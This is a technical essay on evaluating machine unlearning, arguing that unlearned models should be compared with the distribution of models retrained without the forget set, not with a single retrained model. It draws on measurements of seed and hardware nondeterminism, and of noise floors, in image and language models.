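# Judging machine unlearning against many retrained models instead of one

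## Why retraining without the data gives many possible models

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from some of its training data. Interest in it grew out of requests for deletion. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants no longer wanted anyone to use their data. Thousands of classifiers had already learned from the collection. Developers may also want to remove data because it is mislabeled, copyrighted or deliberately poisoned. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi point out in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) that erasing a record from a database may keep it out of future models but does not remove its influence on existing ones.

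Developers train the original model on all the data. The forget set contains the examples whose influence they want to remove, and the retain set contains the rest. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone produces a retrained model. The forget set had no part in making this model, so the field treats retraining as the standard of success.

Retraining a large model from scratch can take weeks, and a service with frequent deletion requests would have to do it again each time. Developers can reduce the work by splitting the data into parts, training a separate component on each, and retraining only the components that held forgotten examples. But Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) note in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that every component must be retrained if the forget set is spread over all the parts, and that such mixtures may also predict less well.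 Most researchers therefore work on approximate unlearning, which starts from the original model and alters its weights. Typical methods train the model a little longer on the retain set, increase its error on the forget set, or teach it wrong labels for the forgotten examples. In a 2023 unlearning competition with nearly 1,200 teams, Triantafillou and colleagues limited every entry to roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes.

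Approximate unlearning methods for neural networks rarely come with a useful proof that they work, so researchers have to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. This comparison is difficult because retraining can produce many different models.

### Unlearning as a match between distributions

A denotes the training algorithm and D the full training data. When A trains a neural network, it draws random numbers for the initial weights and the order of the examples, and a training seed fixes those draws. Even with the seed fixed, small differences can remain because parallel processors add rounded numbers in a varying order, which is called hardware nondeterminism. A(D) is therefore one random draw from a distribution of models, and so is A(D∖S), the result of training on D without the forget set S. The reference distribution is the distribution of models that a stated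 retraining procedure produces.

Some simple models escape the problem. Where the training loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, there is only one retrained model to find, as Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, observe. The early literature could lean on cases of this kind. Neel and colleagues credit Cao and Yang (2015) with the term "machine unlearning" and with a notion of deletion for deterministic procedures only. Ginart and colleagues remarked that the right output was fairly obvious for a deterministic model, and that nobody had yet defined it for a randomised one. Their definition, which Georgiev and colleagues write for a whole forget set, is now called exact unlearning:

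U(A(D), S) =ᵈ A(D∖S)

U is the unlearning algorithm. It may also be random, in which case an unlearning seed fixes its draws. The symbol =ᵈ means equality in distribution, so for any set of models, both sides have the same probability of falling in that set. The definition does not require an unlearned model to match any particular retrained model. Two retrained models generally differ, and both are perfect results. Retraining satisfies the definition trivially, and for neural networks the only known ways of satisfying it involve retraining at least part of the system.

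The approximate version allows some slack. An algorithm U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S) ∈ T] + δ

For example, T could be the set of all models that classify a particular photo correctly. The probabilities come from the random choices in training and unlearning. The factor e^ε (e is about 2.718) caps how many times more likely an outcome can be on one side than on the other, and δ is a small extra allowance added to that cap. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning again.

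Suppose that 20% of retrained models classify a certain forget-set photo correctly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the cap is about 1.105, so the share of unlearned models that get the photo right must lie between 18.1% and 22.1%. With ε = 1, it may lie anywhere from 7.4% to 54.4%, which is a weak guarantee. The allowance δ matters most for rare outcomes. If only 0.1% of retrained models had some trait, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, up to about 1.1% of unlearned models could have it, which is eleven times the share among retrained models.

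The relaxed definition in Ginart and colleagues' appendix had only one of these two inequalities. They acknowledged that retraining could then produce some models that deletion never would, so an observer who saw one would know it came from retraining. Later the same year, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, bounded the ratio of the two probabilities on both sides, between e^−ε and e^ε, and added the version with δ. The form comes from differential privacy, a standard under which adding or removing any one record hardly changes the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Neel and colleagues, whose paper later authors usually date to 2021, extended the guarantee to long sequences of additions and deletions. They also distinguished a requirement on everything the system stores from a weaker one on the published model alone.

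The versions differ in how much they cover. Guo and colleagues require the bound to hold for every dataset and every example that someone might remove. Triantafillou and colleagues require it only for one fixed dataset and one forget set. They acknowledge that this version is weaker, but it is also closer to what an evaluator can hope to test.

Guo and colleagues show that closeness to a retrained model does not prevent someone from detecting that an example was in the training data. In their example, a linear regression starts with all weights at zero, and only the i-th training example has a non-zero i-th feature. The i-th weight ends up non-zero if that example was in the training data and stays at exactly zero if it was not. If an unlearning method shrinks the weight to 0.001 (an invented figure), the result is very near the retrained model, but anyone who looks at the weight can still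 tell that the example was there. If T is the set of models whose i-th weight is exactly zero, retraining always produces a model in T and the unlearning method never does, so no ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1.

### What evaluators measure

Nobody can check the two inequalities over every possible set of networks with millions of weights. Evaluators fall back on quantities that they can compute, nearly all of them taken from a model's outputs:

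- The accuracy gap on the forget set is the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the examples to be removed, and stands in for how well the method has forgotten.
- The accuracy gap on the retain set shows damage to what the model should have kept.
- The accuracy gap on test examples, which neither model trained on, shows damage to its general ability.
- In membership inference, an attacker guesses from a model's loss or confidence whether an example was in the training data, and the evaluator checks whether the attack does any better on forget-set examples than it would after retraining.
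- Distances between outputs, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measure how far two sets of predicted probabilities lie apart. Georgiev and colleagues apply one to margins, where a margin is a score for how strongly a classifier prefers the correct class over the others on one example.
- Distances between weights measure how far apart the parameters themselves lie, with the weakness that the regression example exposes.

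Forget accuracy means little without a reference, because a retrained model is often right about images it has never seen. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) removed 5,000 random images from the training data of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their retrained model got 86.32% of the removed images right, about the same as its 85.91% on test images. When the forget set consists of whole classes, the retrained model scores zero on it because it has no label for those classes. An unlearning method that reduces forget accuracy to zero may therefore have succeeded perfectly if whole classes were removed, but may have badly damaged the model if the removed images were random.

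The definition of "unlearning accuracy" also varies between papers. It means accuracy on the forget set in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) and one minus that accuracy in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), so a high figure in one corresponds to a low figure in the other.

Many authors fold the gaps into one number. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced the tug-of-war score:

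ToW = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

The score equals 1 when all three accuracies match those of the retrained model. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) also uses it. In one test, which removes ten dog and cat classes from a 200-class image collection, the paper's best variant has accuracy gaps of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.88 percentage points, so its score is 0.9996 × 0.9996 × 0.9912 = 0.9904. The runner-up scores 0.9893. Nearly all of the difference comes from 0.17 percentage points in test accuracy.

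### How many retrained models stand behind a score

Each of those gaps is measured against a retrained model. Zhao and colleagues state the (ε, δ) definition and explain that it concerns distributions because different seeds give different weights, but they define their score as a function of one unlearned and one retrained model. They run each unlearning algorithm three times, or six for the more variable ones, but the formula doesn't account for variation among retrained models. Scoring an unlearned model by its distance from one retrained model, called a single-reference comparison, is common in practice in 2026.

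Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues define training as a map from datasets to probability distributions over models, but they retrain only one model, which they call the oracle. They rank eleven settings by their gaps from the oracle, reported to two decimal places, with no repeats and no error bars. The setting they recommend has a forget gap of 0.56 points, or 28 of the 5,000 images. Computing time can hardly be the reason they stopped at one retrained model. Retraining took 4 minutes and 46 seconds, compared with about three minutes for each unlearning run, so ten retrained models would have taken less than an hour.

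Error bars do not always show how much retrained models vary. Tang and colleagues print a "±" beside each score in their main table, but it measures the spread across three different forget requests, each run with one seed. An appendix repeats one of the three requests with three seeds. In their table of distances between internal features, the retrained model's entry is "0 by construction", as it would be for any model compared with itself.

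*PURGE* (2026) takes its results for retraining and for the competing methods from a table that a different group published in 2024. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* gives a single figure for retraining per metric and dataset. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports differences in forget accuracy and attack success from "a baseline version" that its authors trained from scratch.

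*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) does better, averaging everything over three seeds and reporting the spread of the retrained models too. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pool (450 images) to forget, the retrained models have a mean forget accuracy of 94.22%, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points. If the accuracies are normally distributed with that spread, two retrained models will differ by about 1.4 points on average, though this figure is rough because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The table gives retraining an average gap of 0.00 ± 0.00, but a second batch of retrained models would show a nonzero gap from the first. That gap is the noise floor, the difference that a metric shows between retrained models, where nothing is left to unlearn. The best method in the same comparison has an average gap of 1.21 points over four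 metrics. This is not directly comparable with 1.4, because the average includes retain accuracy, which hardly varies. But the two are close enough in size that a reader needs the noise floor to interpret the score, or to choose a tolerance, the largest difference from retraining that should count as a pass.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread habit of training one original model and then running the unlearning method from it with 3, 5 or 10 unlearning seeds, which leaves out all the variation that comes from training. In the paper's own experiments, retrained models usually varied less across training seeds than unlearned models did. Even if retrained models vary much less than the models produced by an erratic unlearning method, their variation can still be large compared with the gap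 between two good methods.

A few research groups do compare distributions. Triantafillou and colleagues train many original and retrained models with different seeds, then apply the unlearning method to each original. They estimate ε from how well an attacker can tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones on each forget-set example. Georgiev and colleagues similarly compare the spread of margins.

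## Where the differences between retrained models come from and how large they are

Training goes through the examples in small batches, usually in a new random order for each epoch (one full pass through the data), and adjusts the weights after each batch. Other parts of training can be random besides the initial weights and data order. Image models often train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each photo (data augmentation), and many networks use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. The training seed can fix these random choices too.

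Hardware nondeterminism remains even when the seed is fixed. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In the notation of *Verde* (2025), (a + b) + c can differ from (a + c) + b. With the invented values a = 100,000,000, b = 1 and c = −100,000,000, the first sum is 0 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because values near a hundred million are 8 apart and a + b rounds back to 100,000,000. Adding c before b gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can change from run to run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two further software causes: automatic selection among several algorithms for the same operation, and "atomic" operations, in which threads update a shared number in whatever order they reach it.

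Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested cuDNN, Nvidia's library of basic neural-network operations. The library's nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by 0.003% in one test. Developers can't control this nondeterminism with a seed. They can only switch it on or off, and switching it off slowed the library by about 15%.

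Switching it off also makes runs repeatable only on one kind of machine. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a run can repeat perfectly on its own GPU and still disagree with an identical run on a different GPU model. One reason, according to *Hawkeye* (2026), is that matrix-multiplication units of different designs add up their intermediate results differently. Changing the software version can have the same effect. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites guidance from PyTorch, a widely used training framework, that identical results are not guaranteed across releases. An evaluator who retrains a model a year later on newer equipment should therefore expect a different model, even with every seed unchanged.

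### How much each source contributes

Summers and Dinneen gave each source of randomness its own seed. To measure the effect of one source, they held all the other seeds constant, set cuDNN to its deterministic mode and trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. To measure the effect of cuDNN, they fixed every seed and let the library run nondeterministically. The networks had 14 layers and were trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, reaching about 90% accuracy on its 10,000 test images.

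| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware nondeterminism (cuDNN) | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Each standard deviation is uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02 points, so the rows are hard to tell apart. The combined standard deviation of the four sources is 0.26 points. If they made separate contributions, their variances would add up and it would be about 0.47. Any one source alone produces nearly all the variation, and hardware rounding produces about as much as entirely new initial weights.

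The pattern held on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Two 18-layer networks disagreed on about 21% of the images, whether everything varied between them or only one bit did. The pattern also held for a small language model, where pairs of runs disagreed on about 17% of predictions.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with 4,000 runs per setting and found that the result depends on the length of training. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying everything. After a single epoch, one source alone gave 25–40% less spread than all sources together. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in a small two-class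 network, where the sources had distinguishable effects at epoch 2 but hardly differed by epoch 50.

In an older experiment on hardware, Morin and Willetts (2020, *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 fifty times with the same seeds and fifty times with different ones. They report a standard deviation of test accuracy of 0.020 with fixed seeds, which is 74% of the 0.027 they report with varied seeds. Read as fractions, these are 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, roughly ten times what Summers and Dinneen found on CIFAR-10. Yet the standard deviation of the loss in the same table is only 0.003, which looks too small beside an accuracy spread of two points. The two columns may be swapped. The accuracy spreads would then be 0.30 and 0.35 points, close to other measurements, and the ratio would be 87%.

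By either ratio, fixing the seeds removes only a small part of the spread. But an evaluator shouldn't use two points as a typical figure for CIFAR-10. Morin and Willetts also conclude that GPU randomness dominates the other sources, but their design can't show this because they never varied the seeds while keeping the GPU deterministic. Summers and Dinneen did, and they found a spread just as large.

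### Why a tiny change grows

The last row of the table comes from the smallest change a 32-bit number allows. In one example, Summers and Dinneen trained a network deterministically, then trained it again with a single initial weight altered by one bit, a difference of about 5 parts in 10 billion. The two networks' accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74% after one epoch, 30.85% and 41.27% after three, and 90.0% and 90.12% at the end. Despite similar final accuracies, pairs of such networks disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images on average.

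Training can amplify tiny differences between networks because every update depends on the current weights. If two copies of a network differ by a billionth in one weight, the next batch changes them in very slightly different ways, which adds to the difference. A linear classifier can tolerate this because its loss has a single lowest point, and in Summers and Dinneen's linear model a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions. The loss of a network with a hidden layer has many low regions separated by higher ones, so two nearly identical copies can end up on different slopes, and further training then moves them apart. When Summers and Dinneen added one fully connected hidden layer, the disagreement caused by a one-bit change rose from zero to 23.4%.

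Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied training with all randomness removed. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed the copy slightly and finished training both on identical batches. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A high barrier means that the networks have settled in different low-loss regions. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier, but the same kind of change made 0.5% of the way through had a much smaller effect. The two networks might still have learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the functions differ.

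Summers and Dinneen's models varied nearly as much when randomness began only after 50 of the 500 epochs, so they found no such short sensitive period. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical. Ordinary retraining has randomness throughout, so controlling it only at the start would do little to make the results repeatable.

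Some designs produce more consistent models when retrained. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, pairs of networks eight times as wide as the standard one disagreed on 3.8% of images, while pairs an eighth as wide as the standard one disagreed on 40.8%. Kwok and colleagues combined a wider, shallower network with a slower start to training, which reduced the barriers caused by changes at the start of training but did not remove them.

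### The same seed does not produce a twin

Retraining with the original model's seed still changes more than the missing data. Suppose the original run used 50,000 images in batches of 500, and the forget set is 500 images picked at random (invented numbers). The first batch held five forgotten images on average, and the chance that it held none is below 1%. Retraining has to replace those images or use a smaller batch, so the two runs almost always diverge at the first update. In most training code, the same seed also gives a different order when the list of examples is shorter, so the later batches have little in common.

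Jordan multiplied one random weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch had a similar effect. In short training runs, sharing a seed still reduced disagreement somewhat, from about 8.5% with different seeds to 7.0–7.5% with one altered weight.

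So after long training, a model retrained with the original seed is just one more draw from the reference distribution. If the original model classifies a forgotten photo correctly and the same-seed retrained model gets it wrong, the missing data may be the reason, or the photo may be one that half of all retrained models get wrong.

### Stable averages and unstable predictions

Accuracy varied by about a quarter of a percentage point between Summers and Dinneen's models, even though any two of them disagreed on more than a thousand of the 10,000 test images. Each model avoids some of another's errors but makes about as many new ones, so their accuracies stay close. The classification of one person's photo could therefore change with every retraining, even when accuracy barely does.

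Models that predict the same labels can still differ in confidence. Banerjee and colleagues trained 100 small networks and compared each with the average of the others. Two of the networks had similar accuracy and disagreed with that average to a similar degree, but one was unsure about noticeably more images. A membership inference attack that relies on confidence can therefore give different results on retrained models whose predicted labels match.

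Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths to study how test accuracy varies between runs. After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. To test whether the best runs had produced better models, he divided the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average.

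Almost all of the spread in accuracy came from the particular images in the test set. Jordan separates the variance on a finite test set from the distribution-wise variance, the variance in accuracy that would remain with unlimited new test images from the same source. He estimates a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the spread on the test set.

The explanation is that getting one image wrong makes a network hardly more or less likely to get another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. If every image were a separate biased coin flip, the standard deviation of test-set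 accuracy would be 0.145 percentage points, close to the observed 0.149.

Jordan also explains why this variation has to exist, using a property called class-wise calibration. If 30% of retrained models call each of a group of images a cat, then about 30% of those images really are cats. Take a two-class problem and a group of images that a share q of models labels positive. Under calibration, a share q of the images is truly positive, and the models miss those with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q of the images are negative, and the models mislabel them with probability q. The error rate for the group is therefore 2q(1 − q). Whether a random model is right about any one of these images has variance q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. With independent errors, the variance of accuracy on n test images is then approximately

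error rate / 2n

With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test images (invented numbers), the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.7 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class problems made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between them. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance. A calibrated training procedure that makes errors will vary in accuracy between runs on any finite test set.

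Jordan found exceptions in which some runs really are better than others. In one, he fine-tuned the two main sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task). For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set but only 0.21 distribution-wise. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Subtracting the distribution-wise variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for both sizes, so nearly all of BERT-large's extra spread came from real differences in quality between runs. Runs also differed in quality when training was short, with a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.52 points after four epochs, and when the test images were unlike the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet photos had a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.257 points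 on a collection of sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photos.

### Language models

In unlearning experiments on language models, retraining often means repeating only the fine-tuning, from the same pretrained weights. This may reduce the variation between retrained models, since Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are generally far less sensitive to small changes than networks with random weights. However, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive for BERT on some tasks and for OLMo, a more recent open language model.

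The measured differences between retrained models range from a fraction of a point to complete failure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models of 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They repeated one configuration with three seeds. The seed set the data order and the starting values of the small set of added weights they trained. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. With only three runs, they couldn't tell whether the low score reflected an ordinary wide spread or an occasional failure. If it was a failure, a standard deviation describes the reference distribution poorly, because most retrained models would score close together and a few would score far from the rest.

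Results vary less between training runs in some settings. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports only 0.3 points of variation over three runs. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three seeds gave accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%, but all three shared the result of two earlier training stages, so these figures exclude any variation those stages would have added.

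The outcome can also depend heavily on what the evaluator measures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, although random sampling of its answers may account for part of that range. The largest differences appear when training is close to failing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 with three seeds after flipping 40% of the labels. One run lost no accuracy, another lost 11%, and the third collapsed.

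Individual answers vary more than averages here too. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five random seeds on 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across seeds, while two models disagreed on 5.2% of the answers. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation was 2.83 points and the disagreement was 20.9%. The paper lists these standard deviations in a column mislabeled "variance".

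The most thorough public measurements of models trained from scratch cover small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and training loss had spiked in both.

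Other pretraining results also show that averages vary little between runs. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation in the loss of a 111-million-parameter model over five seeds, except at the highest learning rates. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times on different data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the score on one task ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Because the three runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, these figures probably understate the variation between fully retrained models. Repeating the full training takes so much compute that *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead estimates noise from the last few saved versions of a single run.

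### How the size of the forget set changes the spread

A randomly chosen forget set is effectively a small test set for a retrained model. The evaluator needs to know how much accuracy varies between retrained models on those particular examples. The tiny distribution-wise variance that Jordan found does not guarantee that this variation is small.

Let pᵢ be the share of retrained models that classify forgotten example i correctly. For one random retrained model, the result on that example is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Forget accuracy is the average of n such results. If they are independent across runs, their variances add, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n²:

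Var(forget accuracy) = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n²

If v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the standard deviation is √(v/n). An example adds nothing to v if every retrained model gets it right or every one gets it wrong. The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, when half of the models get the example right.

We can estimate v roughly from two retrained models. The probability that exactly one of them is right about example i is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so v is half the share of examples on which exactly one is right. Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images. That figure includes images that both got wrong in different ways, so v was at most about 0.054. Jordan's more accurate networks had a v of about 0.021, which follows from his predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images. The table below uses v = 0.05, a realistic value for an image classifier that is right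 about 90% of the time. The middle column assumes normally distributed accuracies, and the last column uses an invented correlation of 0.01 between errors on different examples.

| Size of forget set | Standard deviation, independent errors | Average gap between two retrained models | Standard deviation, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points | 3.9 points |
| 500 | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
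| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |

On a forget set of 50 images, an unlearned model that differs by two or three points from a retrained one is therefore no further from it than another retrained model would typically be. On 5,000 images with independent errors, the same gap would be strong evidence of a difference. For the 450-image forget set used by Mirlach and colleagues, the formula gives 1.05 points, close to the 1.24 they measured over only three seeds.

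The choice of examples to forget also adds variation. *RULER* (2026) repeated its experiments with five different random forget sets, averaging over training seeds each time. The standard deviation of one of its metrics reached 0.112 on forget sets of 12 examples or fewer and was at most 0.015 on sets of 1,000 or more. Evaluators should distinguish this from the variation between retrained models. *SUPREME* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 38 points over ten seeds for the gap between unlearned and retrained models, but every new seed also changed the forget set and the unlearning run.

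Correlated errors change the formula. If the errors on any two examples have correlation ρ and every example has the same variance v, the variance of forget accuracy becomes

(v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the standard deviation levels off at √(vρ) instead of shrinking toward zero. With v = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, that limit is 2.2 points. A correlation too small to notice in any single pair of examples can make the spread on 5,000 examples seven times as large as it would be with no correlation.

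Judging by Jordan's exceptions, this is likely when training is short, fine-tuning is unstable, or examples are unlike the rest of the data. Forget sets can easily meet the last condition. If a developer removes every photo of one person, or every document from one source, the retained data may contain nothing similar, and each retrained model may get the whole group right or wrong together. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw an extreme version on a logic test. Changing the seed cut one model's accuracy on statements whose correct label was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it now answered "unknown" to many of them, while its accuracy on the other two classes stayed the same. With errors like these, adding more examples of the same kind to the forget set would hardly reduce the spread.

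When the forget set is a whole class, every pᵢ is zero or very close to it, and so is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Forget accuracy then has almost no spread across retrained models, so its noise floor is about zero. The models can still differ in which wrong labels they give the photos and how confident they are in those labels. If the forgotten class is cats, for example, one model might call 60% of them dogs and another 45% (invented figures). An evaluator who compares predicted probabilities or the results of a membership inference attack on the same photos therefore needs to measure the noise floor for that metric separately.

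## Choosing which sources of randomness the comparison should include

Before retraining any models, an evaluator has to decide which differences between them the comparison should include. The phrase "a model retrained without the forget set" doesn't specify this. The new model could start from new random weights or from a pretrained checkpoint, meaning the saved weights of a model already trained on other data. The developer could keep the old learning rate or search for a better one.

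The evaluator can divide these choices into two lists: c for the choices that stay the same in every run and z for the choices that change from run to run. The reference distribution is then the distribution of

A(D∖S; c, z)

as z varies. Moving an item from one list to the other gives a different reference distribution, and an unlearned model that passes against one can fail against another.

The law of total variance describes the effect on width. Let Y be a metric such as forget accuracy, and let C be one choice that could go on either list. Then

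Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The first term is the average spread that remains when C is fixed, and the second is the spread caused by the mean of Y changing with C. Fixing C removes the second term, so on average it narrows the reference distribution, but it also ties the result to one value of C. When C is the initial weights, the second term is small after long training, by which point the other sources of randomness alone produce nearly all the spread.

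| Choice | Reason to vary it | Reason to fix it | Effect on the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | A developer who retrained would normally draw new ones | An attacker may know them | Fixing them alone changes little after long training, more after short training |
| Data order | Removing examples changes the batches anyway | An attacker may know the order | Same as for initial weights |
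| Hardware | Retraining may happen on other machines | Other people can repeat the audit exactly | If everything else is fixed, hardware alone can restore most of the spread |
| Pretrained checkpoint | The forget set may overlap with the pretraining data | The developer would not repeat the pretraining | Fixing it usually narrows the distribution |
| Hyperparameters | The forget set influenced the old values | A new search for every run is expensive | Searching again can widen the distribution and move its center |
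| Order of training stages | Nobody may know the original order | The developer used one particular order | Mixing orders can widen the distribution greatly |

Developers usually choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, by trying several values on the full data D. Retraining with the chosen values, H(D), gives A(D∖S; H(D)), which still depends on the forget set S through H. This probably matters little if the forget set is a few hundred random photos, but it could matter if it is a tenth of the data. A reasonable compromise is to search once on the retain set and use the result for every retrained model. This removes the dependence but leaves out the variation that repeated searches would add.

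The comparison could also vary the forget set. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) define a game in which an attacker must tell forgotten examples from unused test examples. They average over every way of splitting the data, so each example is equally likely to land in either group and no attacker can have any advantage against retrained models. On a single split, an attack might seem to succeed against a retrained model only because the forgotten photos happened to be easier than the test photos. However, the averaged score describes random forget sets, so it can't show whether a method removed one particular person's photos.

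### When an attacker knows the seed

The strongest reason for fixing initial weights and data order is that an attacker may know them. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) assumes such an attacker and requires (ε, δ)-unlearning to hold separately for every set of initial weights and every data order. This guarantee implies the ordinary one, by averaging over the seeds, but the ordinary one does not imply it.

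Suppose that training has two equally likely seeds and that everything else is deterministic. Unlearning Ann's data gives model M with seed 1 and model N with seed 2. Unlearning Ben's data instead gives N with seed 1 and M with seed 2. Someone who sees the model but doesn't know the seed can't tell whose data the developer removed, because M and N are equally likely in both cases, but someone who also knows the seed can.

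Once the attacker knows the initial weights and data order, only randomness inside training or unlearning can hide the difference. Certified methods, which come with a proof, add noise for this purpose, but most heuristic methods don't. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained and unlearned models, guessed from the results which batches had been in the forget set, and converted their success into a lower bound on ε. The bounds were very small for two certified methods but frequently exceeded 50 to 60 for heuristic methods. At ε = 50, the permitted ratio between two probabilities is about 5 × 10²¹.

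Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of which sources of randomness to fix, because a nearly deterministic method is unlikely to do well under this definition. The result is still relevant if the developer has published the seed or the attacker is an insider. The audit can refute a claim that ε is small, but a low bound doesn't prove it.

### A seed study with a fixed checkpoint

These choices affect how to read the three-seed study in the *Unmerge* appendix, which uses the five tree classes of a 100-class photo collection as the forget set. Tang and colleagues state that the seed controls only the initialization, while data order and augmentation stay the same. For models trained from scratch, each seed therefore gives a new original model and a new retrained model.

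For models that start from a pretrained checkpoint, even the initialization is fixed. Retraining is then deterministic given the data order, so all three seeds share one retrained reference, which adds nothing to the reported spread. Tang and colleagues attribute the spread to training the original model and to the unlearning methods. But the original model also starts from the fixed checkpoint and trains in a fixed order, so it's unclear what the seed changes in that run. If hardware nondeterminism made the original models differ, it would have made retrained models differ too, and the shared reference would be just one of several possible retrained models.

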